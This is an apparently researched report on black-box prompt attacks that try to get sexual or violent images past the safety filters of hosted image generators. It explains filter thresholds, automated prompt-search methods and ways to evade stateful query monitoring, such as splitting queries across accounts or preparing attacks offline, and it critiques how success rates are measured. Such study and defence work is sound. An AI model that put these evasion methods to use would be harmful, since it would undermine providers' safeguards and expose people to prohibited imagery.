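# Black-box prompt attacks on hosted text-to-image generators: how they work, how often they succeed and why they transfer

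## How hosted image generators screen requests

Text-to-image generators are programs that make a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Anyone can download some of them and run them at home. This report covers hosted generators, which are reachable only through a company's website or its API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). OpenAI alone handles 4 billion images a week, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

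Companies that run hosted image generators prohibit certain pictures, including sexual and graphically violent ones, and enforce the rules with automatic checks around the model. In a black-box prompt attack, someone tries to get a prohibited picture past those checks through the wording of the prompt alone. The attacker sends a prompt, looks at what comes back and changes the wording, and a program can repeat this process many times.

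### From prompt to picture

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network called the text encoder then converts the tokens into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The encoder has learned from large collections of text, often paired with pictures, to give similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. For example, "a puppy" and "a very young dog" get similar vectors although they have no noun in common.

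In a diffusion model these numbers steer the removal of noise. During training, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate that noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, subtracts a part and repeats this over a series of steps until a picture remains. The prompt has its effect at every step. Commonly the program makes two estimates each time, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and stretches the difference between them:

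estimate used = estimate(empty) + *w* × [estimate(prompt) − estimate(empty)]

With *w* = 1, this is the estimate made with the prompt. A larger *w* makes the picture match the wording more closely but usually reduces variety. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt normally gives a different picture on each run, so a prompt that has produced nine harmless pictures may still produce a harmful one.

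A multimodal model, which handles text and pictures together, can generate images without diffusion. DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier line of image models, used diffusion, but the image generation built into GPT-4o in March 2025 is autoregressive (OpenAI, 2025). An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, as a chatbot produces text. For pictures, each element is a token that stands for part of the image. The model picks each token according to probabilities that depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Because the generator is part of the chat model, it can apply all of that model's knowledge to a picture, and it accepts both images and text as input, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Users therefore need to describe less of what a picture should contain.

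### One request through a safety stack

A service's safety stack is all of its checks, including any refusals by the model itself. A prompt filter checks the request before an image is generated, and an output filter checks the finished image. Developers seldom describe their stacks in detail. OpenAI outlines its own in system cards, which describe a new model's risks, tests and safeguards. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated September 8, 2026, presents a stack with the same foundations as that of the previous version, Images 2.0.

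Some screening happens before users submit any requests. OpenAI runs safety classifiers over its training data to prevent or reduce the use of harmful material, including explicit material. A model trained on few such images should be less likely to generate them, though the filtering may not remove them all.

When a user asks ChatGPT for a painting of a medieval battle, a large language model checks the request against OpenAI's policy before the image model receives anything. The policy presumably permits a battle but prohibits a close focus on mutilation, so in this first check the language model has to judge from a few words what kind of picture the user wants. If it finds a violation, the service refuses the request.

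A request that passes goes to the image system, where a second model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, examines all the text and any pictures given to the image tool. When a user uploads a photograph and asks for a change, the stack analyses the photograph and the instruction together, since each could be harmless alone. If the monitor finds a violation, the image system doesn't generate anything.

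OpenAI gives no reason for checking the text twice, but the text that reaches the image tool may differ from what the user typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which the system can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before it generates an image. A check on the user's prompt alone would miss anything added in those steps.

The model's training also acts as a safeguard during generation. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn requests for prohibited pictures into safe pictures where it can, so the user still receives a picture, but not the one requested. The monitor then checks the finished image before the user sees it. If a battle scene is too gory, for example, the service withholds it even if the request was innocent.

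Enforcement can also come after a request. OpenAI says it monitors use both live and offline, and sometimes suspends accounts when it detects continued misuse. It gives details only for biological risks, so it is unclear how well these reviews catch people seeking sexual or violent images.

In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI assigns the first check to "safety classifiers", while in the Images 2.5 card it describes checks based on language models, a difference that bears on prompt attacks. A traditional classifier learns the boundary between safe and unsafe content indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled. A safety reasoning model instead receives the written policy along with the content and returns a verdict with its reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains this distinction for two downloadable models of the second kind. The company recommends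 them for nuanced subjects and for harms that change quickly, when speed matters less. OpenAI first developed the approach for internal use, but it has not said how closely the checks around its image generator resemble the released models.

### What Images 2.6 changed

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it. The main new feature is the ability to make animated GIFs. The model draws a sheet of successive frames, which then play in a loop, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

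Animated GIFs break an assumption behind the output filter that checking a picture covers everything in it. A violation can lie in the movement or the order of the frames even when each frame is acceptable alone, according to the account of the card in Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but conceded that violations through motion remain hard to detect. Arab48's account doesn't suggest that the sequence of checks for still pictures changed, and OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference from Images 2.5 in its own tests.

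Two smaller changes let a request include more than a text prompt. Developers can now use the API to mark regions of an image for editing, which previously only ChatGPT users could do. Mediasat also reports a new setting for how much the model plans a scene before drawing it.

### What the user sees

Black-box access means that a person can send prompts and see the results, but has no access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour), its code or its filters' scores. Every ordinary user of a hosted generator has this kind of access. The following table shows what it involves for a stack like the one OpenAI describes.

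| Stage | What the user sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check before generation | A refusal | The reasoning behind the verdict, and how close the request came to passing |
| Check of text and image inputs | A blocked result | The exact text that reached the image tool, and the monitor's verdict on it |
| Generation | Nothing until it ends | The intermediate steps, and whether the model toned the request down |
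| Check of the output | An image or a blocked result | The withheld image, and the reason for withholding it |
| Later review | Usually nothing; in some cases a suspended account | The patterns that lead to a suspension |

OpenAI does not say in its system cards whether users can tell a blocked prompt from a blocked image. The difference would be informative, because a blocked image means that the prompt passed the input filter and the model drew something prohibited.

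A harmless picture is also ambiguous, because the model may have misinterpreted the prompt, or interpreted it correctly and steered away from it. The user still learns from each attempt at least whether a picture came back and, if so, what it showed. Automated prompt search depends on a program collecting the small amount of information from each of hundreds of requests.

Such a prompt search should produce a conspicuous run of similar requests from one source, but providers may not examine those requests together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing safeguards check each request individually for API customers whose data it does not retain. In August 2026 the company previewed a system that looks for patterns across related requests, with a rollout due to start in September. The system is not specific to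 images, and it is not yet known how well it would recognise a prompt search.

### NSFW content, stealthy prompts and success rates

NSFW ("not safe for work") content here means sexual or graphically violent imagery that a service's policy prohibits. Each company writes its own policy, so one service may allow an image that another prohibits. OpenAI also tests its image models for hate, extremism, self-harm, political content and several other categories, which fall outside this definition.

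A stealthy prompt looks harmless to a filter or a human reader but yields a prohibited image. An explicit request that gets past a weak filter may be a successful attack, but it is not stealthy. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, Mindgard, a British AI security company, found a good example of a stealthy prompt, an instruction that contained no request for graphic content but still led ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised pictures.

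The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. It depends on what counts as an attempt and on who or what judges success. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another model, and two judges can disagree about the same picture.

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 shows how much depends on the denominator. The company used prompts that it had written to provoke violations across all its policy categories, and counted a picture as prohibited when an automated grader reached that verdict by consensus over ten judgements. In the standard mode the grader marked 685 of 3,112 pictures as prohibited, and the filters would have missed 27 of these. That is 3.9% of the prohibited pictures, or 0.9% of all pictures. In the thinking mode the filters would have missed 58 of 464 prohibited pictures, or 12.5%, which looks about three times as bad. But the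 thinking mode had produced far fewer prohibited pictures to begin with, 464 out of 6,944, so the missed ones come to 0.8% of the total, slightly less than in the standard mode. The relation is a product:

success rate = share of attempts that yield a prohibited picture × share of those pictures that the filters miss

For the standard mode this gives 22.0% × 3.9%, and for the thinking mode 6.7% × 12.5%. Counting only the prompts that get past a prompt filter doesn't fully measure either factor, because a prompt that passes can still produce a harmless picture or one that the output filter stops.

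The success rate also depends on whether it counts single tries or repeated ones. If a single try succeeds with probability *p* and tries are independent, at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Real tries are not quite independent, and a service may suspend the account first. Still, the same prompt on the same system could be reported as 1% or 63% successful, so readers cannot compare success rates without knowing whether each refers to single tries or series of tries.

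### Other routes to the same pictures

People can also obtain such pictures without attacking a hosted service. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it on their own machine and choose whether to use a filter. Without a filter, there is nothing to bypass, so a success rate in the sense above has no meaning.

Others alter a model's weights by training it further on pictures of their choice. This can teach the model to draw what the developer kept out of the original training data, or make it less likely to refuse. A prompt attack leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user gets the same model. Some services permit sexual or violent pictures, and a user who requests one within the rules has not circumvented anything.

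People can seldom tell from a picture found online which of these routes produced it. OpenAI attaches provenance metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, and it has tools that help assess whether a picture came from its products. These marks can indicate the service but not the prompt. A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture came from elsewhere, because metadata is easily lost when people copy and re-upload pictures.

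Researchers can take an open model, attach their own filter and use the combination as a stand-in for a hosted generator. An attack on this stand-in is still black-box if the search uses only prompts and results. But a commercial service may have a much more elaborate filter than the one the researchers chose.

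## Laboratory experiments with automated prompt search

Researchers usually test prompt attacks on an open model with an added filter, as a stand-in for a hosted generator. They list requests that the filter should block. A search program rewords each request, submits it to the filter and the model, and uses the result to choose the next wording. It stops when it gets a prohibited picture or reaches the query limit. A judge decides which pictures count as successes.

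*SneakyPrompt* (2023) tested how robust safety filters were, and reported generating NSFW images with OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and bypassing many open-source filters on Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model. *BSPA* (2024) focused on stealthy prompts. In its tests on seven image generators, attacks succeeded more often on those without a text filter.

### Model, prompts and judge

The open model is most often a version of Stable Diffusion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated attacks on added filters. All six ran on Stable Diffusion, and four of them faced only a text filter, with no check on the finished pictures. Researchers still use old versions. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, to stay consistent with earlier studies.

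Some experiments replace the filter with an edited model, whose weights researchers have changed to stop it from generating certain content, such as nudity. The algorithm then searches for a prompt that brings the erased content back. The prompt can include prohibited words, because there is no filter to block them.

Test prompts can come from ordinary users or from earlier attacks. *Disciplined Diffusion* used 931 nudity-related prompts from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a public collection that people had picked from a website for AI pictures. It also used prompts produced by the SneakyPrompt program to represent attackers who adapt to a filter. But released prompts are a fixed test set and can't adapt to a defence that didn't exist when the program found them. A new search might get past the defence more often.

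Papers usually check images for nudity with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. It doesn't detect violence, and different papers turn its detections into different measures. *Disciplined Diffusion* reports the share of detections that a defence removes compared with the unprotected model. Stable Diffusion's own image filter removed 71% to 75%, depending on the prompt collection. The share of prompts it stopped may differ, since one image can contain several detections.

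*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the attack success rate as the share of prompts whose picture the judge labels unsafe. It treats the generator and all its safeguards as one system that takes in a prompt and returns a picture. This definition suits a black-box experiment because it doesn't depend on which safeguard failed.

The result is still only as reliable as the judge, and common judges flag some pictures that human annotators don't, as *RISE* (2026) illustrates. If a search also uses the judge's verdicts as feedback, it may find pictures that the judge wrongly flags instead of pictures that break the rules. *DiSCO*, which searches for safer prompts, avoids the equivalent problem by guiding its search with pictures that people labelled and using NudeNet only for the final evaluation.

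### Searching under constraints

Let *t* be the prohibited request and *p* a candidate prompt. The program has to solve this problem:

maximise similarity(picture(*p*), *t*)

subject to prompt filter(*p*) = pass and output filter(picture(*p*)) = pass

The last condition does not apply when an experiment uses only a text filter. *Disciplined Diffusion* also limits how much the new prompt may differ from the original.

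The goal conflicts with the conditions. The original request should give the closest picture, but the filter blocks it, whereas a request for an empty beach passes but produces only an empty beach. A solution has to be a prompt that the filter accepts but that still makes the model draw the prohibited picture. If the filter were perfect, no such prompt would exist, however many queries were made.

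Many filters can be evaded because they use a threshold. *Disciplined Diffusion* describes a type of filter that compares the prompt's vector with those of prohibited concepts and blocks the prompt if it is too close to any of them. A prompt just beyond the threshold passes, even if a person would see little difference between it and a blocked one. The developer can extend the threshold to block prompts farther from the prohibited concepts, but the filter then also blocks more innocent requests.

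The program can't see the threshold and has to infer it from the replies. A reply of "pass" or "block" carries at most one bit of information. If the filter blocks 95% of candidates, the average is much lower:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Most replies are then blocks that the program could have predicted, which is one reason a search can take many queries. A returned picture is more informative because the program can measure how closely it matches the request and favour the candidates that match best. Zhang and colleagues think pass-or-block replies help attackers, so the defence in *Disciplined Diffusion* instead returns a picture with the offending regions blurred.

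*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which covers attacks on text models, distinguishes these visible signs of success from feedback taken from the model's internals. Someone who has the weights can calculate which small changes to the prompt would bring the result closer to the target. Three of the six filter attacks in the 2024 survey rely on this white-box access. Researchers can still try the finished prompts on a hosted generator, but they could not run the search itself there.

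### An invented filter against dogs

Zhang and colleagues note in the survey that some researchers ban harmless content in their experiments to spare their readers. Suppose a filter bans pictures of dogs, and a program may send 40 queries for each request on its list.

For one request, the filter accepts 2 of the first 20 queries. The program uses these replies to choose its next 20 candidates, and the filter accepts 7 of them. Only two of the nine accepted queries produce a dog.

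A paper could describe this outcome in several ways. The filter let through 9 of 40 queries (22.5%), and 2 of 40 (5%) produced a prohibited picture of a dog. Counted by request, the attack succeeded, because a request needs only one such picture to count as a success. If the program repeats the procedure for 20 requests and gets at least one dog picture for 12 of them, the success rate per request is 60%. If all 800 queries produce 24 dog pictures, the success rate per query is 3%.

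The increase from 2 accepted queries to 7 suggests that the feedback helped, but chance could also explain it. A comparison with a second program that ignores all replies would be more convincing. Suppose the filter accepts 3 of that program's 40 queries for the same request, and none of the 3 gives a dog. The first program then appears to do better, with 6 more accepted queries and 2 more dogs. The comparison is fair only if both programs have the same number of queries, and one request is too few to settle whether the feedback helps.

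The picture also depends on the random starting noise. A search that stops at its first picture of a dog may have found it by luck, so the winning prompt may fail when someone runs it again. If ten more runs of that prompt produced four dogs, an experimenter who reported only the first picture would record a success, even though the prompt failed in six of the ten reruns.

### What different searches vary

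Programs that vary single words make small changes to a request and keep those that help. The black-box programs in the 2024 survey use standard methods to decide what to try next. For example, a genetic algorithm builds new candidates from the best earlier ones, while Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results to estimate which untested candidate is most worth trying. Small steps make it easy to tell which change affected the reply, but they also produce long series of similar prompts.

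Other programs rewrite the whole sentence, now often with a large language model. In one approach from the survey, a classifier rates each picture and the language model uses the rating to guide its next attempt. A rewrite can change many things at once, so the program may need fewer attempts to get away from a blocked wording, but this also makes it harder to tell why an attempt worked.

A search can also look for general strategies, meaning ways of rewording that work for many requests. The program tests a strategy on a range of requests and revises it based on the overall result. *RISE* (Red-teaming via Iterative Strategy Evolution) works this way. It calls the target three times for each prompt it evaluates and gets a separate picture each time. Any calls used to develop the strategies are extra, so a method with few queries per prompt can still require many in preparation.

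Researchers can train a language model to write the prompts by rewarding it for those that succeed. The training stores the results of earlier attempts in the model's weights, so its later prompts should succeed more often without a new search. Most of the queries happen during training, which can take place entirely on a stand-in for the hosted generator.

The table compares the four families. Its query entries are relative because the actual number of queries depends on the filter and on when the program stops searching.

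| What the search varies | Main feedback | Queries | Traces for a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | Pass or block, and closeness of the picture to the request | Many for each request | Series of near-identical prompts, often with odd wording |
| Whole sentences | The same signals, or a rating passed to a language model | Probably fewer for each request | Fluent prompts that differ in wording but share a meaning |
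| General strategies | Results over many requests | Many in development, then few for each request | A common pattern across unrelated requests |
| A trained prompt writer | Rewards during training | Many in training, then few for each request | Little on the live service if training took place elsewhere |

These categories overlap, since a model trained to write prompts can also revise them after each reply. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, instead divide attacks by the part of the system they exploit. They distinguish searches for alternative wordings from attacks on the text encoder's internal vectors and from attempts to revive content that developers have erased from a model. They warn that a defence against one kind of attack may not work against another, so a filter that stops every word-by-word search in an experiment may still fail against a fluent rewrite.

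### What a defender can see

Because a search on a hosted generator sends its queries through the provider's systems, the provider can compare them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applied this idea to image classifiers, which attackers try to mislead with slightly altered pictures. The proposed defence keeps a history of each account's queries, checks it for signs of an attack in progress and cancels the account if it detects an attack.

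Such defences are called stateful because they take earlier queries into account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a common form, in which the system stores past queries, measures how similar each new one is to them and reacts when the similarity exceeds a set threshold. One defence of this type, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that later attacks got past it.

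The same paper points out that innocent queries can also resemble each other, as successive stills from a security camera do. False alarms could be a larger problem for image generators, because someone who wants a better picture of a castle may send 20 versions of the same request. To a system that only compares prompts, this looks much like a search. Counting rejections would help to tell the two apart, since most of the castle prompts should pass the filter, while the invented dog search had 31 rejections in 40 queries.

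Another approach is to flag accounts that send many queries close to the classifier's threshold. The flag can come too late, because an attacker who gets that close has probably almost succeeded. An attacker with several accounts can also divide the queries among them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that an attacker who knows the defense compares individual queries can make each one just different enough from the last to avoid detection.

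A prompt search can change every word, but its successful candidates have to produce the same prohibited picture, so they should remain related in meaning. A system that compares meanings across a series of prompts might detect this similarity where a comparison of words would not. The experiments above used image classifiers and don't show how well this would work for prompts.

None of this detects a search run elsewhere. The 2019 paper excludes attacks prepared entirely offline, because they leave no series of queries to examine. A person who finds a prompt on a downloaded model and sends it once to a hosted service looks like any other user, though the prompt may not work there.

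Attack prompts used to be easier to recognize by their wording. In the 2024 survey, all but four of the attacks that sought prohibited pictures produced ungrammatical prompts, which a grammar checker could flag, and those four used language models. According to *DiSCO*, newer attacks of this kind produce readable prompts that evade both automatic detectors and human reviewers. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of diffusion-model safety, also mentions research on more natural prompts and on searches with fewer queries, both of which make an attack harder to notice.

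### What the laboratory controls

Researchers who run a generator on their own machines can keep everything constant except the part they want to study. The model doesn't change during the experiment, and nobody suspends their account. They can use the same starting noise for two prompts, so that a difference between the pictures comes from the wording. Unlike users of a hosted service, they can also switch off the filter and see what the model would have drawn from the blocked prompts. They can then tell whether prohibited pictures are rare because the model seldom draws them or because the filter catches them.

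A fair comparison of filters must also include harmless prompts, because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) set each detector to wrongly flag at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts (5%). They then tested the detectors on eight collections of unsafe prompts, six for nudity and two for violence.

At this setting, an ordinary text classifier caught 46% of the prompts in one nudity collection but only 11% in another, I2P, which consists of users' prompts rather than prompts found by automated search. A filter can therefore miss many prompts that nobody optimised against it, so experimenters need to measure this baseline before attributing misses to the search program. These percentages cover only prompts, and some of the missed prompts may have produced harmless pictures.

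Results varied even more for GuardT2I, a filter that translates the text encoder's vectors back into ordinary language. Of the prompts made with an attack called Ring-A-Bell, it caught about 84% of those for nudity but about 25% of those for violence. Testing only nudity prompts would have made the filter look much more effective than it was.

### A weak stand-in for a live service

An open model with one filter lacks most of the safeguards of a hosted generator. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, language models check the request and then the input to the image tool, the image model may avoid producing a prohibited picture, and a monitor examines the result. A prompt that passes a text classifier in the laboratory has passed a safeguard comparable to only one of these.

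The chosen filter may also not cover the content being tested. According to the survey, the image filter supplied with Stable Diffusion checked mainly for sexual content and ignored gore. A violent image could pass it without any attack, so a success rate measured with violent images would show very little about how well the search works.

Results also depend on the age of the model. In the *DiSCO* experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 1,439 prompts from four published nudity attacks, ran them on four open models without added defences, and used NudeNet to check the images for nudity.

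| Open model | Average success rate over the four attacks |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% |
| Flux | 40.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% |

The lower rate for Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't prove that it resists attacks better, because the test reused finished prompts, some of them from white-box searches that used the internals of other models. These prompts may fail on a newer model because it draws less nudity or interprets their unusual wording differently. A new search on each model, with the same number of queries, would help separate these explanations.

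Testing old prompts on new targets also affects comparisons outside image generation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a general test of attacks on AI models, does not test its attacks on any model that was used to create or tune them. It also warns that originally reported success rates may not hold for its targets, which are more varied and often newer.

Using Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a stand-in probably makes attacks look easier than they are on a live service, but it could also hide weaknesses. The model has a small text encoder and no chat model in front of it. A hosted generator built into a chat model may produce the intended image from an indirect description that the older model would turn into an unrelated picture. The hosted generator may also add details to a short prompt or combine the prompt with an uploaded photograph, and a laboratory search that varies only the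 text would miss any resulting violations.

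## Studies that re-check the reported success rates

Papers that propose a prompt attack usually measure its success with their own prompts, judge and counting rule. Some report high rates even for a commercial service. *RISE* cites 85.71% for the FGPI method and 31.33% for RPG-RT, both on DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image model from 2023. Other researchers have since rerun many of these attacks. They reproduced most of the results on open models, but the success rates fell steeply when they counted only images that break the rules or tested a commercial service.

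### Repeating the original experiments

*PixJail* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated eleven attacks with the prompts, image models, filters and measures of success from the original papers. One language model planned the program from the paper, another wrote it, and a third checked the result and sent it back for correction. The researchers checked the evaluation code by hand. Seven of the attacks came with published code, and some, such as MMA-Diffusion, are white-box attacks.

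The team then tested all eleven attacks with the same prompts, filters and judge. The targets were GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, and three versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Attack | Rate in the original paper | Rate when repeated | Common test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Common test, GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 54.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 0.8% |
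| DACA | 30% | 28.3% | 94.5% | 2.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 93.7% | 90.5% | 49.7% | 3.1% |
| JPA | 90.9% | 91.1% | 49.7% | 3.3% |
| JailFuzzer | 100% | 100% | 50.3% | 1.1% |
| HTS | 81.5% | 89.4% | 64.1% | 2.7% |
| DiffZOO | 59% | 59.6% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 92.8% | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| R2A | 90% | 73.9% | 92.3% | 3.9% |
| Low-Effort | 71.5% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 1.9% |

The paper gives an average error of 2.1%, but gaps above and below the original rates partly cancel in that figure. The mean absolute gap is 3.8 percentage points. It is 1.4 points for the seven attacks with published code and 7.9 points for the four without. The largest gap, 16 points for R2A, may come from details that the original paper left out, such as sampler settings or the judge's threshold.

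The method also made close agreement more likely, because when a repeated rate was too far from the published one, the software rebuilt the attack and kept whichever version came closer. The match therefore shows that the published rates are attainable under the stated conditions, but a team that didn't know those rates might have got results further from them.

The common test changed the success rates far more than repeating the experiments did. DACA's rate rose from 28.3% to 94.5% on the same image model, and SneakyPrompt's fell from 100% to 53.0%. SneakyPrompt's original figure was a bypass rate, which counts images that get past the safety filter. Published rates depend heavily on the filter, the prompts and the counting rule, so comparing rates from different papers is a poor way to judge which attack is better.

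Every attack had a success rate below 4% on GPT-Image-2. An automated judge decided which attempts succeeded, and when successes are this rare, a few wrong verdicts could account for a large share of them.

### Passing the filter and producing the picture

In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured the steps of an attack separately. They put one filter before the image model and one after it, then ran five attacks on 400 prohibited requests, which covered sexual and violent content, hate, disinformation and other categories. They used GPT-4o to judge the pictures that came through, and people then checked its judgments.

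The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are typical of the seven open models in the comparison:

| Attack | Passed both filters | Also harmful according to GPT-4o | Also harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |

PGJ is seven times as successful as SneakyPrompt by the first measure but slightly less successful by the second. PGJ and DACA both use a language model to rewrite the request. The rewritten prompt often passes, probably because it keeps little of the prohibited request, and the picture is then harmless too.

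Having people check the pictures lowered no success rate in *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025) by more than half a percentage point, or 2 requests in 400. Jin and colleagues write that people often didn't confirm the harm in pictures that had passed the filters, but their table shows that GPT-4o had already rejected most of those pictures. The human check could not have raised a rate either because, according to the supplement, a picture counts as human-verified only if both GPT-4o and a majority of five annotators call it harmful. Harmful pictures that GPT-4o missed were therefore left out of the count.

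Some experiments ban harmless content, so a success in them doesn't involve a harmful picture. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) describes SneakyPrompt's set of 100 prompts about dogs and cats, and an attack called UPAM that uses ten classes from a public picture collection, including boats, birds and clocks. Such tests can show that a search gets around a filter, but not how a model trained to avoid nudity responds, because developers don't train models to avoid these harmless subjects.

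The test prompts may also be mislabeled. Jin and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 prompts in I2P, the collection from which *Disciplined Diffusion* took 931 nudity-related prompts. The annotators put only 122 of the 4,703 (2.6%) in the sexual category, compared with 17.7% under the original labels. They classified 36.3% as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright problems. Some of this disagreement may not come from labeling errors, since a person reading a prompt can't see what a particular model will draw from it. A study of stealthy prompts needs prompts that look harmless and yield nudity. But for a test of prompt filters, many of these labels are doubtful, and a filter that lets such a prompt through hasn't necessarily failed.

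### Counting images, prompts or tries

A rate per prompt is higher than a rate per image, for the same reason that repeated tries succeed more often than single ones. If 2% of images are prohibited, independently of each other, and a paper counts a prompt as successful when at least one of its three images is prohibited, the rate per prompt is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ = 5.9%

*RISE* counts its own method's results in this way.

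The Low-Effort attack in the table above had four tries per request, while most of the others had one. If the tries were independent, its 71.5% success rate would mean about 27% per try, the lowest of the published rates and just below DACA's.

RPG-RT's 31.33% success rate on DALL·E 3 is a rate per image. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025), which introduced the method, tested ten requests, generated 30 images for each, and used NudeNet to classify the results. The rate corresponds to 94 of 300 images. Images for the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so these 300 images provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would. Three requests that nearly always worked and seven that never did would give almost the same rate, and a different choice of ten requests could change it a lot.

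*RISE* contains an example of such clustering. It tested an attack modelled on FGPI, using a program that rewrote each of 75 prompts five times. About 2.9% of the images counted as violations. If these had been spread at random, roughly 14% of the prompts would have produced at least one violation, but only 6.7% did. The formula for independent tries is therefore a poor way to convert one paper's per-image rate into another's per-prompt rate, and a paper would have to publish both counts to allow the comparison.

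A call budget can also be mistaken for a sample size. A search that makes 2,500 calls to a service at three calls per prompt has tested at most 833 prompts, and any margin of error should be calculated from the number of prompts. *RISE* gives no such margins for its main results on commercial services.

### How often the judges are right

White Circle, an AI security company, published *RISE* as a preprint in September 2026. Its staff labelled about 1,300 generated images from several services and compared their labels with the verdicts of judges that earlier papers had used. They sorted the images into no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations.

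A judge's precision is the share of the images it flags that really are violations, and its recall is the share of all violations that it flags. For nudity on DALL·E 3, White Circle had 189 labelled images, of which 53 were violations. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Flagged images (violations among them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | about 6 (4) |
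| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | about 24 (6) |
| Q16 | 0.27 | 0.57 | about 111 (30) |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | about 120 (42) |
| Calibrated judge | 0.67 | 0.70 | about 55 (37) |

NudeNet missed 49 of the 53 violations. It flagged only six images, so one more mistake would noticeably change its precision of 0.67. InternVL2, a model that answers questions about pictures, caught most violations but flagged nearly two thirds of all the images. Since 28% of the images were violations, flagging every image would give a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 1. InternVL2 did little better than that, and one detector from an earlier paper had exactly those scores.

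The introduction to *RISE* reports somewhat lower scores for the old judges than its table does. It gives NudeNet a recall of 4% to 8% on well-defended services, while the table has 5% to 24% for nudity, depending on the service. It also gives InternVL2 a precision below 0.3, but the table has values up to 0.35.

The same judges did much better on Leonardo.ai, where 137 of 258 labelled images were violations. NudeNet reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.55 there. The judges probably did better because a permissive service lets unmistakable nudity through, while strict filters leave mostly ambiguous pictures. A judge that works well enough on an open model can then fail on strictly filtered services, which researchers most want to test.

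#### What calibration involved

The calibrated judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that can examine images. White Circle used it without retraining. The team wrote strict criteria for each category and had the model score each image from 0 to 1, counting a score of 0.7 or more as a violation. During small trial runs, they looked at wrongly flagged images and tightened the criteria. They made no further changes to the wording once the comparisons began.

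Two papers could judge the same images with the same model and report very different success rates because they used different thresholds. On a slightly different set of 177 DALL·E 3 images, Gemini had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.77 at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, every flagged image was a real violation, but recall fell to 0.09.

Other models can also serve as judges if they don't refuse the task, but a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge. On 582 labelled images, six capable models agreed with Gemini 75% to 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242 images, and a newer and stricter Gemini model found only 30% of the violations at the 0.7 threshold.

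Calibration worked less well for violence. On DALL·E 3, the calibrated judge had a precision of 0.53 for graphic violence, so annotators judged that almost half of the images it flagged were not explicit violations. On Google's Nano Banana 2, its precision was 0.38. Whether an image is violent often depends on context, such as whether a red liquid is blood. NudeNet, which is designed to detect nudity, didn't detect any of the violent images.

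#### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 images and 100 of them truly violate the rules. InternVL2 would catch 79 of these and, with a precision of 0.35, flag 79 / 0.35 ≈ 226 images in all. NudeNet would catch 8 and, with a precision of 0.67, flag 8 / 0.67 ≈ 12. The reported success rate would be 22.6% with InternVL2 as the judge and 1.2% with NudeNet, while the true rate is 10%.

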